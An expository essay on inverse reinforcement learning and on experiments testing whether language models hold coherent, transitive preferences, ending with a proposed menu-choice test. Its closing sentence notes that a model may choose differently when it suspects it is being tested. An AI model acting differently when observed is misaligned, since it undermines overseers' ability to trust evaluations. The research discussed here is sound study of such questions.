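Machine learning researchers often try to infer an agent's goals from a long series of connected decisions, such as a driver's turns on the way to work, and rarely ask it to rank menus. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced this inference problem in 2000 as inverse reinforcement learning, although economists had studied a close relative, dynamic discrete choice, since the 1980s. Rawat and Rust survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The largest application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

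The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent is in a state s and takes an action a, which leads to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s, a) and brings a reward R(s, a, s′). The states here are situations the observer can see, such as being at a certain junction, rather than possible tastes. The agent tries to maximize its total reward, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for the reward function given a policy, whereas reinforcement learning searches for a good policy given a reward function.

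### How an action resembles a menu

An action leads to a state, and each state has its own set of things the agent can do next. Choosing an action is therefore partly like choosing a menu. If the agent acts as well as possible afterwards, the value of taking action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′|s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], with the sum over all s′.

V(s′) is the highest Q-value of any action available in state s′, just as a menu's value to a diner who knows their tastes is the utility of its best dish.

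The economists' version is even closer to the theory of menus. In a model that John Rust published in 1987, each action gets a random bonus at every step, which the agent sees and the observer doesn't. The value of a state is the average, over all possible bonuses, of the highest value of Q(s, a) plus the bonus. This is a weighted sum over subjective states, with one subjective state for each pattern of bonuses. For the distribution Rust assumed, it equals T · log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/T), where T measures the size of the bonuses. If T is 1, adding a second action worth 4 to a state with one such action raises the state's value from 4 to about 4.69, so this agent values flexibility. But Rust assumed the distribution of the bonuses, whereas Kreps and his successors tried to infer the subjective states from choices.

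A more basic difference is that the agent values a menu only for what it will choose from it, while an action brings its own reward and also affects which state comes next. The observer sees only the combined effect of the reward and the next state on the agent's choice. The environment also fixes which continuations are available, so the observer usually can't design them to test the agent. However, the observer sees what the agent does at every stage, as in Ahn and Sarver's data, which record both choices of menus and choices from them.

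### A diner and a bus

Suppose a diner is either at home or in town. Each hour at home, the diner can stay in, for a reward of 1, or try to catch a bus, which comes half the time. In town, the diner can stay, for a reward of 6, or walk home. No other move brings any reward, and γ is 0.5.

Staying in town forever is worth 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12. At home, trying the bus is worth 4 and staying home is worth 3. In town, walking home is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2. The best policy is therefore to try the bus until it comes and then stay in town.

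Real agents don't always do what is best, so most methods assume some noise. A common assumption is Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/T). The temperature T now measures how error-prone the agent is (many papers use its inverse). This agent values each state by its best action and then chooses imperfectly, so it doesn't value flexibility in the way Rust's agent does. If T is 5, the diner tries the bus 55% of the time when at home and stays 88% of the time when in town.

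*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows that the other reward functions that would produce the same frequencies are exactly those we can reach by combining two kinds of change.

The first is potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. We pick any number Φ(s) for each state and set

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

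Over a whole history, the added terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state. This changes the value of every plan from a given state by the same amount, so the agent's choices stay the same.

The second is redistribution over successor states. If an action can lead to several states, we can raise the reward for one outcome and lower it for another, as long as the average stays the same:

Σ P(s′|s, a) · R₂(s, a, s′) = Σ P(s′|s, a) · R₁(s, a, s′), for every s and a.

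The table shows an example of each. The shaping uses a potential of 12 in town and 0 at home.

| What happens | Original reward | After shaping | After redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in at home | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tries the bus and it comes | 0 | 6 | −5 |
| Tries the bus and it doesn't come | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Stays in town | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Walks home | 0 | −12 | 0 |

The original diner enjoys being in town. The second enjoys the ride, gets nothing from town itself and hates the walk back. The third dislikes the ride and likes standing at the bus stop. For all three, trying the bus is worth 1 more than staying in, and staying in town is worth 10 more than walking home, so they behave identically.

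We can also see why nothing else fits. The frequencies reveal only differences between actions in the same state:

T · log [π(a|s)/π(a′|s)] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′),

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. This leaves one unknown number per state, its overall value. Once we choose those numbers, the average reward of each action is its Q minus γ times the average value of the next state. Changing the numbers amounts to potential shaping, and dividing each average among the possible outcomes is redistribution. The same result holds for Rust's agent.

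*IR³* (2026) treats the one-step case, where the state is a language model's prompt and the action is its answer. It shows that comparing the model with a reference model determines the reward up to a constant for each prompt. The free constant β(s) in Ahn and Sarver's theorem has the same effect.

### Removing the ambiguity by assumption

Economists often assume they know the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. If we know that staying in brings 1 and walking home brings 0, we can work out from the two frequencies that an hour in town is worth 6. But a wrong assumption about the walk would give a wrong figure for town and fit the frequencies just as well. Rawat and Rust give an extreme example. In Rust's model, we can always set each action's reward to T times the logarithm of its frequency. This fits any behaviour perfectly and makes every state worth zero, as if the agent had no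 reason to care about the future.

One can also assume that the reward depends only on the current state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a condition on the transitions under which such a reward is unique up to an added constant. The bus example satisfies this condition because staying in always leads home, while the bus sometimes leads to town. Shaping with different potentials at home and in town would therefore give the two actions different rewards, which would violate the assumption.

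An observer using these methods also needs to know what the agent believes about the transitions. A diner who thinks the bus comes 80% of the time, gets 4.5 from an hour in town and loses 3 by walking home would behave exactly like the original diner. An observer who is sure of the reward can instead infer the agent's beliefs from its behavior. Rawat and Rust cite work on professional tennis players that assumes servers want only to win the game and infers what they believe about the effect of serving in each direction.

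### Optimal choices and unknown noise

If the agent never makes mistakes, the observer learns less. Suppose the observer knows every action that is optimal in each state, but sees no frequencies that depend on how much better one action is than another. Skalse and colleagues show that another reward function R₂ then fits if and only if there is a number ψ(s) for each state such that

Σ P(s′|s, a) · [R₂(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′)] ≤ ψ(s),

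with equality exactly for the optimal actions. We can choose any values for ψ, give the optimal actions the average reward that makes the two sides equal, and give every other action anything lower. For example, if ψ is zero everywhere, trying the bus and staying in town bring 0 on average, while staying in and walking home could bring −1 or −1,000.

Even this assumes that an agent with several optimal actions takes each of them at least sometimes. If it might always pick the same one, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every action optimal.

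When choices are noisy, the observer can measure differences in value only by knowing the temperature, T. Doubling all the rewards and T leaves every ratio Q/T unchanged. An observer who doesn't know T therefore can't recover the scale of the reward, in addition to what is lost through shaping and redistribution. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, makes the same point about rescaling.

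This loss matters little if the temperature T is the same everywhere, since the rescaled reward still ranks all policies correctly. It matters more if T varies, as when the diner is careless at home and careful in town. An observer who assumes a single temperature will then mistake carelessness for low stakes, much as an observer of menu choices can mistake a likely state for an important one.

Noise can even make comparisons more informative. Skalse and colleagues consider an agent that compares pieces of histories, including single steps, with Boltzmann noise of known temperature. These comparisons determine the reward of every possible step exactly, because the error rate shows how much two pieces differ in reward, while perfect comparisons would show only their order. If the agent instead ranks lotteries over complete histories by expected total reward, its rankings determine the reward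 up to a positive scale and any shaping that uses the same potential in every possible starting state. This result is close to von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

| Data | Assumed model of choice | What the data determine | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of menus of certain options | Sum of best utilities over states | Which additions improve a menu | Which complete later preferences occur |
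| Ranking of menus of lotteries | Weighted sum over expected-utility states | The states, and probability times stakes up to a common scale | Probability and stakes separately |
| The same ranking, plus choices from menus | The same states at both stages | Probabilities, and stakes up to a common scale | Utility levels across states |
| Action frequencies in every state | Boltzmann, with known temperature, transitions and discount | Differences in value between actions in the same state | Potential shaping and redistribution |
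| The same frequencies | Boltzmann, with one unknown temperature | The ranking of all policies | The scale as well |
| All the optimal actions in every state | No mistakes | Which policies are optimal | How the other policies compare |
| Ranking of lotteries over complete histories | Expected total reward | Total reward, up to scale and a constant | Scale, and shaping with equal starting potentials |

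For many purposes, the ambiguity about the Boltzmann diner's reward doesn't matter. Someone advising the diner about the same town and the same bus can use any reward that fits, because all such rewards rank every policy in the same order.

### Using the reward somewhere else

Suppose the bus service improves, so that the bus comes 90% of the time. Under the original reward, the diner should still try the bus. But under the redistributed reward, trying the bus now brings an average of 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 5 = −4, so staying in becomes better. An observer who had inferred the redistributed reward would have predicted the diner's behaviour perfectly before the change, but would now wrongly advise the diner to stay in.

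Shaping can also change the best policy if the discount factor changes. Suppose we shape the original reward for a discount factor of 0.5, using a potential of 1,000 in town and 0 at home, and then find the best policy with a discount factor of 0.51. The added terms no longer cancel. They have the same effect as subtracting 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 from the original reward for every hour that ends in town, so staying there is now worth 6 − 10 = −4 an hour, and the best policy is to stay at home.

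Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this problem is general. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when the two rank all policies the same way, to 1. If the transitions change at all, some rewards that fit the old behaviour equally well are at the maximum distance of 1 in the new environment. The same holds for any change in the discount factor, unless the agent's actions never affect what happens next.

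These are worst cases. A learning method that prefers small rewards would never choose a potential of 1,000, and might do well in practice. But that preference is built into the method, and the observed behaviour gives no evidence for it.

It is better to observe the agent in more than one environment. According to Rawat and Rust, Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that an agent's behavior in two environments determines its reward up to a constant if the environments' transitions differ enough. Watching the diner before and after the bus company's change would rule out the fondness for bus stops, because a diner who was fond of them would start staying in.

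### When the agent's mistakes are unknown too

Seeing the agent in more environments doesn't help if the observer knows nothing about how the agent turns its reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this link the planner. It takes a reward function and returns a policy, and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer wants to split the policy into a planner and a reward.

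Any reward at all will fit, since we can pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and always returns the observed policy. Suppose the diner always tries the bus when at home and always stays when in town. At least three simple explanations fit:

- The diner wants nothing and follows this routine regardless.
- The diner gets a reward of 1 for each of these actions and 0 for anything else, and always takes whatever pays most immediately.
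- The diner gets a reward of −1 for each of these actions and 0 for anything else, and always takes whatever pays least immediately.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out any of the three above. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any pair that produces the policy contains enough information to reconstruct it, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three explanations adds only a few lines of code to the policy, so they are about as simple as possible.

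A sensible account of a person is probably longer, because it has to specify which choices were mistakes and how large each mistake was. Armstrong and Mindermann mention anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay. A full account must explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of their argument is informal, and their measure of simplicity depends on the programming language.

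Their argument about the sign of the reward is harder to rebut. Any sensible planner and reward can be replaced by the opposite reward and a planner that does whatever the original would do if its reward were reversed. The new pair is almost as simple and produces the same behaviour, but it describes someone who wants the opposite of everything the original agent wants and always fails to get it.

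People often agree when they judge one another's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions about which wants and mistakes are reasonable, and that these assumptions can't come from observing behaviour alone. Even modest assumptions can rule out a lot. Assuming that the agent is more likely to take a better action than a worse one, for example, rules out the reversed explanation. But the agent's choices can't confirm that assumption, just as choices between menus couldn't show whether a diner was weighing probabilities or expecting the worst.

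### When the assumed model is wrong

Skalse and Abate study how wrong a model of the agent can be before the inferred reward misleads. If the observer assumes that the agent never errs, any mistake in that model can make the inferred reward misleading. An observer who assumes Boltzmann noise can be wrong about the pattern of errors and still identify the optimal policies correctly, as long as the agent takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. To rank all the other policies correctly too, this observer can be wrong only about the temperature.

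Rust's agent can violate the seemingly weak condition that the best actions are the most frequent ones. Because the agent values flexibility, it may prefer an action that leads to many decent options over one that leads to a single slightly better option. An observer who assumed the Boltzmann model would treat this preference as evidence about the first action's reward.

Errors about the environment are worse. Skalse and Abate show that if the observer assumes slightly wrong transitions or a slightly wrong discount factor, however small the error, no method based on the standard models can guarantee that the inferred reward is at a distance of less than 0.5 from the true one. They describe this distance as very large. This matters in practice because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

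Small errors in the observed policy can also cause large errors in the inferred reward. Two agents with very weak but opposite preferences both choose almost at random, so a slight error in the observed choice frequencies could make one look like the other. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof shows this problem only for rewards very close to zero, so the result is less worrying for an agent with strong preferences.

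### Agents whose preferences change with time

All of these models discount the future exponentially, so the agent never changes its mind merely because time has passed. Psychologists and economists have found that hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + kt), describes people better. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining brings a reward of −1, exercising at the next step brings −16, and enjoying the benefits a step later brings 30. Going home at any point brings 0.

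With k = 1, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it looks better than going home. After the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. Skalse and Abate distinguish three ways to respond. A resolute agent joins and exercises as planned. A naïve agent joins, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees this and never joins.

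For noisy versions of the naïve and sophisticated agents, behaviour determines the reward up to a modified form of potential shaping. Two rewards fit the behaviour equally well exactly when, in each state, switching from one to the other changes the value of every action by the same amount, with values calculated the way that type of agent calculates them. Exactly how far behaviour determines the resolute agent's reward is still an open question. The proofs cover only environments in which every history ends within a fixed number of steps.

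This ambiguity matters when we want to help the agent act more consistently. In almost any such environment, for any true reward, another reward produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting. The only exception is when the exponential discount factor matches the agent's own discounting over the first step. Even perfect knowledge of a hyperbolic discounter's behaviour is therefore generally not enough to work out what they would do if they discounted exponentially.

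A choice between menus could help show why someone doesn't join the gym. The sophisticated agent goes home without joining, but so would someone who thinks exercise isn't worth the effort. Suppose the gym also offers a contract, at the same price, that commits the member to exercising. The sophisticated agent values ordinary membership, which leaves the option of going home, at −1 and the contract at 1, so it signs the contract. The other person turns down both.

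## Whether language models meet the assumptions

Since 2025, researchers have asked large language models which of two things they would prefer, often thousands of times per model, and checked whether the answers are consistent with each other. These questions are much simpler than a choice between menus. But the menu theorems assume a complete and transitive ranking and expected utility over lotteries, and simple questions can test some of these assumptions.

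### Fitting a utility to a model's answers

Most later work responds to *Utility Engineering*, a 2025 study by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so a program chose which ones to ask about, favouring pairs whose outcomes had similar estimated utilities and had been compared few times. In most experiments the researchers asked each question ten times, and they presented each pair in both orders.

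They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which each outcome's utility is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with its own mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))],

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below z. The larger the language model, the more accurately the fitted utilities predicted its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle.

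Later studies have reproduced this. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted the same kind of utility to seven newer models in four domains, and it predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices (range 88.9% to 100%). In three of the domains the outcomes were numbers of lives saved, so a rule of saving more lives might predict many of the choices. Accuracy was lowest, at 92.1%, for political policies, which had no such rule. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses the same method on 12,500 comparisons among 500 concepts, but gives every concept the same variance.

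The choice of variance matters because a weak but steady preference can produce the same choice frequencies as a strong but variable one. If two outcomes each have a variance of 1 and their means differ by 1, the model chooses the better one 76% of the time. If each has a variance of 4 and the means differ by 2, the frequency is the same. Comparisons with other outcomes help distinguish these cases only because the method assumes normal distributions and independent draws.

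A good fit shows that one ranking predicts most of a model's answers, but not whether the remaining variation comes from noise or from changing tastes. An indifferent agent that picks at random and an agent with two opposite, equally likely rankings both choose each outcome in a pair half the time, so they get the same fitted utilities. Only the agent with two rankings has a reason to keep both of its favourites on the menu.

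In one sense, a random utility model also fits a language model automatically. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that this formula is exactly a random utility model, with the same distribution of random bonuses that Rust assumed. The answer to a single question therefore can't contradict the random utility model, but answers to different questions can if they are inconsistent with each other.

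### A complete and transitive ranking

None of these experiments tests completeness properly. Mazeika and colleagues use a model's confidence in its answers as a proxy, but an agent indifferent between every pair would get the lowest possible score even though its ranking is complete. Buchanan and Foster check only that the model answers with one of the allowed letters, but a model that has to answer A or B has no way to indicate that it finds the options impossible to compare.

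Transitivity is easier to test, and the results depend on the subject. Buchanan and Foster had 12 models choose between investments described by their average return and risk. When eleven of the models preferred investment A to B and B to C, they also preferred A to C at least 95% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 86% of the time.

Moral questions gave worse results. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) asked five models which of two wrongs was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven principles, such as fairness or loyalty, which made 21 pairs. Each model compared all 21 pairs at six levels of severity and in both orders of presentation, giving 60 sets of 21 choices across the five models. The researchers read each choice probability directly from the model's output, so the probabilities had no sampling error.

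A single ranking fitted 36 of the 60 sets (60%), meaning that the model never gave the higher-ranked wrong a probability below one half. The model followed a ranking with a probability of at least 0.9 on every pair in only 8 sets. Only 13 sets (22%) fitted any mixture of rankings, which is what Ahn and Sarver's second stage requires. The mixture test is stricter in one respect. If x always beats y and y always beats z, every ranking in the mixture must put x above z, so x must always beat z, whereas the single-ranking test allows x to beat z only half the time.

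These figures measure the share of sets that contain at least one cycle, while Mazeika and colleagues' much lower rate of under 1% measures the share of triples that form cycles. A set of seven principles contains 35 triples, so even if only 1% of triples formed cycles, up to 35% of sets could contain one. The observed share was 40%.

Averaging can hide such failures. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers across severity levels and orders, the averages for four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings. One of the four was Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose answers hadn't fitted a mixture in any of its 12 sets before averaging.

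| Choice | First set | Second set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| b over c | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| a over c | 40% | 90% | 65% |

The two sets form cycles in opposite directions. The average describes an agent that ranks a first, b second and c third, although neither set fits that ranking.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested transitivity using weaker and stronger versions of the same outcomes. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and used a language model to write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. They compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. If a model prefers an outcome to a statement, and prefers a stronger version to that outcome, it should also prefer the stronger version to the statement. Stronger versions should therefore win at least as large a share of their comparisons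 as weaker ones.

Across 16 model configurations, the share never fell in 59.5% of cases on average. This is a strict test, since losing one extra trial out of 20 counts as a failure. When the models compared two versions directly, they picked the stronger one 97.3% of the time. A simple statistical model based on the strength of each version still predicted held-out choices much better than chance, which supports the paper's point that a utility can fit well even when the choices behind it are inconsistent.

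Letting a model reason before it answered usually helped, as the percentages of cases without a fall show.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Larger models didn't reliably do better, which conflicts with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models are more coherent. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4, both with and without reasoning. Wasson and colleagues tested models only without reasoning, as did Buchanan and Foster, so their results may understate what the same models can do with reasoning. Developers have also released stronger models since.

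### Rewording and reordering

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini kept the same utilities when the questions changed in ways that shouldn't matter. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, changed the labels of the options, and placed the questions after long passages of code. The utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes.

That is good evidence of stability, but a correlation can't show that the models understood the question as intended. The standard prompt asks which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer. It doesn't say that choosing one outcome prevents the other, so a model could take it as asking which piece of news would be more welcome. Rewordings that keep this ambiguity don't test whether models read the question that way.

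The order in which the options are listed causes more trouble. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first option, while the larger Llama 3.3 70B had a weaker bias and GPT-4o had little or none. A model that always chooses the first option can still pass a test of transitivity. If the questions list a before b, b before c, and a before c, its answers rank a first, b second and c third. Swapping the options in every question reverses that ranking.

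Mazeika and colleagues argue that models use "always pick A" to express indifference. They found that averaging over both orders, which turns this habit into an even split, made the fitted utilities considerably more accurate. Buchanan and Foster's results support this interpretation, because most of their models strongly favoured one label only when both options were the same investment.

Indifference is a less convincing explanation for the moral choices. Swapping the order changed the ranking, or changed which triples violated transitivity, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity. In one case, Grok ranked physical harm the worst of the seven wrongs in one order and the second least bad in the other. Indifference could explain this only if Grok was indifferent between wrongs that its answers in a single order ranked far apart.

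Adding a clearly worse option also changes models' choices. Buchanan and Foster added a third investment with a lower return and higher risk than either of the first two, and measured how much the odds between those two changed. The average scores correspond to a change by a factor of about 1.2 for Llama 3.1 8B and about 15 for Gemma 4 31B. If a model almost never picks the third investment, a change in the odds means it has become more likely to pick one of the original two. This violates Gul and Pesendorfer's condition that adding options never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen.

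### Lotteries

To test whether models follow expected utility, Mazeika and colleagues treated lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, as extra outcomes and fitted utilities to them. They then compared each lottery's utility with the average utility of its prizes. The gap shrank as models got larger, including when the model had to work out the odds itself, as with the winner of a future election. This comparison is demanding because the utility scale comes from how consistently a model chooses between outcomes, and that scale need not work for lotteries.

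*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) directly tested completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and found that models satisfied them more often when they could reason first. With reasoning, the small model Qwen3-4B came close to maximising expected winnings. It switched sharply from a sure payment to a gamble once the gamble was worth more on average, and it weighted outcomes nearly in proportion to their probabilities. But when a prompt told it to feel fear, it almost never gambled.

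Qwen3-4B also strongly preferred a gamble with known even odds to an equivalent gamble with unknown odds. Similarly, an agent that is unsure of its later tastes when it chooses a menu may not know the odds of each taste. If a model is as cautious about its own tastes as Qwen3-4B is about gambles, it will violate independence for menus, and no fixed set of weights on its possible later tastes will describe its choices.

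Buchanan and Foster assumed expected utility instead of testing it. They fitted a formula that subtracts a multiple of risk from average return, and found that all 12 models were risk-averse, some nearly four times as much as others. The formula accounted for 89% to 98% of the variation in the scores of the seven models with public weights.

Even a clear violation would be hard to interpret. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which applies its method to language models, notes that the choices in Allais's paradox need not violate independence. On the philosopher Isaac Levi's account, an agent can make those choices because it can't compare some of the options.

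### Stated and acted choices

Almost all of this evidence consists of answers to hypothetical questions. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) distinguishes the general principles a model states from the choices it makes in concrete situations, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that the size of the difference depends on how researchers ask, such as whether the model may answer "equal" or "depends". Mazeika and colleagues took a step towards observing behaviour by asking open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

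Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models do better work when the reward is an outcome they prefer. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. The prompt said that if the work won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome, which was either high or low in that model's ranking. Across 8,400 pairs of prompts, judges who couldn't see the reward preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

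Urging the models to try hard produced the better piece 76.8% of the time, so they could have done better work. They also responded to what the sponsor would fund. When the sponsor would fund something harmful, their work won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no stated reward. So the utilities that predicted 94.4% of choices gave the researchers no useful information about effort. The rankings may still be meaningful, since a conscientious person might prefer one charity to another and still write equally well for both.

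### Choices between menus

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment in which a language model ranks sets of options, pays to keep options open, or pays to commit itself. The closest studies cover only parts of the problem.

*Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (2026) puts models in a bargaining game where the buyer can hold an option to buy at a fixed price. It tests whether the option protects the seller's investment, but doesn't measure how much the buyer would pay for it. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) adapts the marshmallow test, in which children could take one treat now or wait for two. The adapted test measures how long an agent waits, but not whether it would remove the temptation in advance.

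Mazeika and colleagues asked models about futures in which their own preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models were more averse to reversals of their stronger preferences. An agent with that attitude might give something up to commit itself, but the experiment didn't offer the models a choice between menus.

A recent experiment on people would be easy to adapt to language models. In *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026), participants could choose immediately or later between two vouchers, one of which was worth less but protected their privacy. When waiting was costly, 14.4% paid to wait, and when deciding early was costly, 10% paid to lock in the private voucher.

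### A test in two stages

Ahn and Sarver's theorem suggests a fuller test, but applying it to language models is an inference, because the theorem concerns agents in general.

1. Save a starting point, with fixed weights, instructions and conversation so far. From copies of it, ask the model to choose between menus of tasks that it will really carry out, such as {summarise a report} and {summarise a report, fix a program}. Attach a little extra work to one menu, so that accepting the work shows a strict preference.
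2. From other copies, assign a menu regardless of the model's ranking. Let the model read something that might affect what it wants, then let it pick a task. Repeat this many times to find out how often it picks each one.
3. Compare the two stages. If the model accepts extra work to have a task on the menu, it should sometimes pick that task. If it sometimes picks a task, and would still do so if the task were slightly worse, it should accept at least a tiny amount of extra work to have it.

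Some of this is much easier with language models than with people, because each run starts with no memory of the others. We can also easily repeat a choice hundreds of times. If a model never picks a task in 300 runs, we can be 95% confident that it picks it less than about 1% of the time.

Sampling creates a new problem, however, because softmax gives every token some chance of appearing, as Buchanan and Foster note. Taken literally, this means the model picks each option some of the time. Ahn and Sarver's first axiom could then never fail, and the second would require the model to value having every option, however bad. The experimenter would need to set a minimum frequency that counts as "sometimes", or let the model's reasoning vary from run to run and then take its highest-scoring answer.

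Varying a model's reasoning doesn't guarantee that its tastes will change either. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a model's favoured action changed six times on average during its reasoning before the model settled on one. The model might have been working out its preferences, like the agent in Ergin and Sarver's theory, for whom thinking takes effort, or it might have been wavering.

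Copies help here too, because we can save the model's state after it has reasoned and have each copy choose from a different menu. Lin suggested a version of this for people. If the model has settled on a ranking of three tasks, its pairwise choices should never form a cycle, whereas coin tosses would form one a quarter of the time. The menus should be short, because models seem to choose less consistently from long ones. In one comparison in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026), all eight models changed their choices more often on legal questions with 32 options than on those with four, although the questions themselves also differed.

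Ahn and Sarver take the agent's beliefs from its later choices, so under their method a model that predicts its own choices poorly would look like one with unusual stakes. Asking the model how often it expects to pick each task could reveal the mistake, provided the model reports the same forecast it uses when choosing a menu. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues already combine a model's reported probabilities with its decisions to work out which costs would justify those decisions.

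The model has to have the same weights in both stages, because further training can change the agent. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to adopt two attitudes to risk, and its choices closely matched both. Mazeika and colleagues trained the same model to follow the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Subjective states inferred before such training might not describe the model afterwards.

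A model's choices under test may also differ from its choices elsewhere if it suspects that it is being tested.
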